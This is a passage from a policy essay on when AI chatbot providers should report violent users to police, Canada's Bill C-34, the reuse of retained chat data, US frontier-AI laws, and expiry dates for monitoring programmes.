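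British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen (2026), *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). The RCMP is Canada's national police force. Nobody knows yet whether the claim is right. Police would have had eight months to act, but they would have needed legal grounds to do more than talk to her.

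### Should providers report more people?

People who plan violence rarely say when they will act. A provider sees only what they type, but the police may know about a gun in the house or an earlier threat, and two weak signs could add up to a strong one. Banning a user without reporting them can make matters worse, because the provider can no longer see what they type and nobody else starts looking.

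The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in Smith v. Jones (1999) supports reading "imminent" loosely. A psychiatrist had learned that a criminal defendant planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure despite lawyer-client privilege because there was a clear risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable group and the danger was imminent. It treated imminence as urgency and did not require a date. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold, requiring hosting services to report information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, though it is uncertain whether an AI chat service counts as a hosting service.

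The main objection to a lower threshold is the number of harmless people it would expose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers see 100,000 accounts with violent content each year, and 20 of those users will later attack someone. A strict threshold refers 800 accounts, including eight future attackers. A looser one refers 10,000, including 16. Each additional attacker requires 1,150 additional referrals, nearly all of them about people who would have hurt nobody. Some would be novelists, and others would be frightened by their own thoughts and looking for help. OpenAI has defended its caution by pointing to the distress of having police turn up at a user's home. If users expect police visits, those who most need to talk to someone may stop talking to the AI.

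A legal duty to report wouldn't automatically settle which cases must be reported. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a statutory standard probably wouldn't "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI said it had. She wanted a law drafted narrowly to protect users' privacy but that still requires a report when there is deep concern about safety.

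OpenAI's revised criteria seem defensible if the company still requires specific facts that suggest real violence, not just a violent subject. What happens after a report should also matter. A check of police records is much less intrusive than a visit from officers, so weaker evidence can justify it. But a provider can't be sure which one its report will lead to.

### Canada's bill

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. According to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), the bill's police notification rules respond directly to Tumbler Ridge, and it is uncertain whether current law imposes any duty to report.

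The bill would not clearly impose one either. Under the first-reading version published by the Parliament of Canada, large chatbot services would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police about a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm. The text doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Services would also have to report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The commission would issue guidelines on when to contact the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Services would not have to search proactively for all harmful content.

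Critics fear that these disclosure rules will work like a duty to report. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that they expose users' chats to police review. The fear is reasonable, because fines for some breaches could reach 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), and no company wants to explain to a regulator why it reported fewer people than its rivals. The bill doesn't require a count of how many notifications turned out to involve a real danger. The commission would need that figure to tell whether a threshold was too high or too low, and police would have to help supply it.

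Another, milder provision requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. Software could do this without any employee reading the chat. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it might help someone who is wavering. A provider could also do it on much weaker evidence than a police report requires.

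The bill gives social media users more protection than chatbot users in some respects. Users can ask a platform to reconsider when it removes their posts as intimate images or child abuse material. Platforms must keep removed posts that incite violence for one year and then destroy them, unless a legal order requires otherwise. The chatbot rules contain no similar right of appeal and no deletion date. Canadian courts could provide some of the missing protection if they treated a reporting rule as a search by the state. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

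A House of Commons committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), but the governing party's majority lets the minister decide which ones pass.

### When safety data serves another purpose

When a company stores conversations to catch attackers, its product teams, opponents in court and the police may want them too. EU case law forbids authorities from using stored telephone data for a less important aim than the one that justified storing it. By analogy, a provider that keeps chats to prevent biological attacks shouldn't use them to improve its marketing copy or let the police use them to solve a burglary.

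Product improvement is the most tempting new use. In August 2025, Anthropic gave people on its personal plans a separate choice about whether it could train models on their chats, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. In September 2026, 404 Media revealed that OpenAI had paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, according to Tom's Guide (*OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*). A user who accepts that a few safety reviewers may open a flagged chat hasn't agreed to let contractors read it for other reasons. The danger of a cyberattack can't justify reading chats to improve a product, so the company needs another basis, such as consent. Training a misuse classifier on confirmed attacks is easier to defend because it serves the original aim.

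A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had erased. This obligation lasted until late September. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their outputs. Anthropic's 30-day deletion rule for its strongest models could be overridden in the same way, because it exempts data that the law requires the company to keep.

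Police use is the hardest to exclude. De Mello Barreto notes that American law lets providers volunteer information when they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, and few people would want a provider to ignore a murder plot it found while looking for hackers. A workable rule might allow reports of serious threats to life whatever the original purpose, but bar searches of the archive for lesser crimes, because each new use would become an argument for storing more.

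### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

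These laws are about catastrophes, and Tumbler Ridge would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and in which the model plays a specified part, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

The main duties don't cover users' privacy. They set no rules on how long a developer may keep conversations, who may read them, or when it must tell the people concerned. A published framework may reveal that a company monitors its users, but the company could comply fully while reading far more than it needs. An Illinois auditor who checks whether safeguards are strong enough may have no reason to check whether they are too intrusive. California's law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but an employee who complained that reviewers were browsing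 harmless chats would have to rely on other laws.

The audit would be well suited to closing this gap. An auditor who already has access to a company's safety records could also sample its access logs, count the innocent conversations that reviewers opened, and check whether the company deleted what it promised to.

### Why monitoring grows and how it shrinks

Monitoring tends to grow because missed threats are more visible than needless reviews. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient" (DW reports). Executives don't have to apologise to the thousands of people whose chats reviewers opened needlessly, since most of those people never find out. Anyone asked to end a monitoring programme also has to consider the public blame they could face if an attack follows.

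Expiry dates force supporters to make their case again, but this helps only if someone demands evidence. France ordered general data retention on national security grounds for one year in October 2021, and has renewed the order every year since. The United States offers a more encouraging example. Congress ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it, and created a narrower programme with an expiry date. The National Security Agency abandoned that programme in 2019. The following year, a federal privacy board reported that it had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI didn't already have. The legal authority then lapsed. Public exposure, an independent body with access to secret figures, and a deadline all helped to end the collection.

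The pressure on AI providers to relax monitoring has come from large customers, and people on personal plans gained nothing when Anthropic softened its storage rule. Anthropic deletes most stored messages after 30 days, but the rule itself has no end date. Individuals need a deadline for ending such rules that doesn't depend on bargaining power.

Renewing approval every six months would keep up with most changes in the models. To keep a monitoring step, the provider would have to show the approving body how many serious cases only that step had found, how many innocent conversations human reviewers had read, and whether a milder design now worked as well. If it couldn't, the step would lapse and the provider would delete the messages it had kept for it, except those still needed for a specific case. Some changes should trigger an earlier review, such as the release of an open-weight model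 with the same dangerous ability, or a clear improvement in refusals or instant checks.

The renewal should concern a specific danger, such as help with finding software flaws, rather than frontier models in general. There will always be a newest and most capable model, so there would never be a reason to end a rule for "the frontier". A provider could still monitor a new model closely for a new ability, while people who use older models for ordinary work return to lighter checks.
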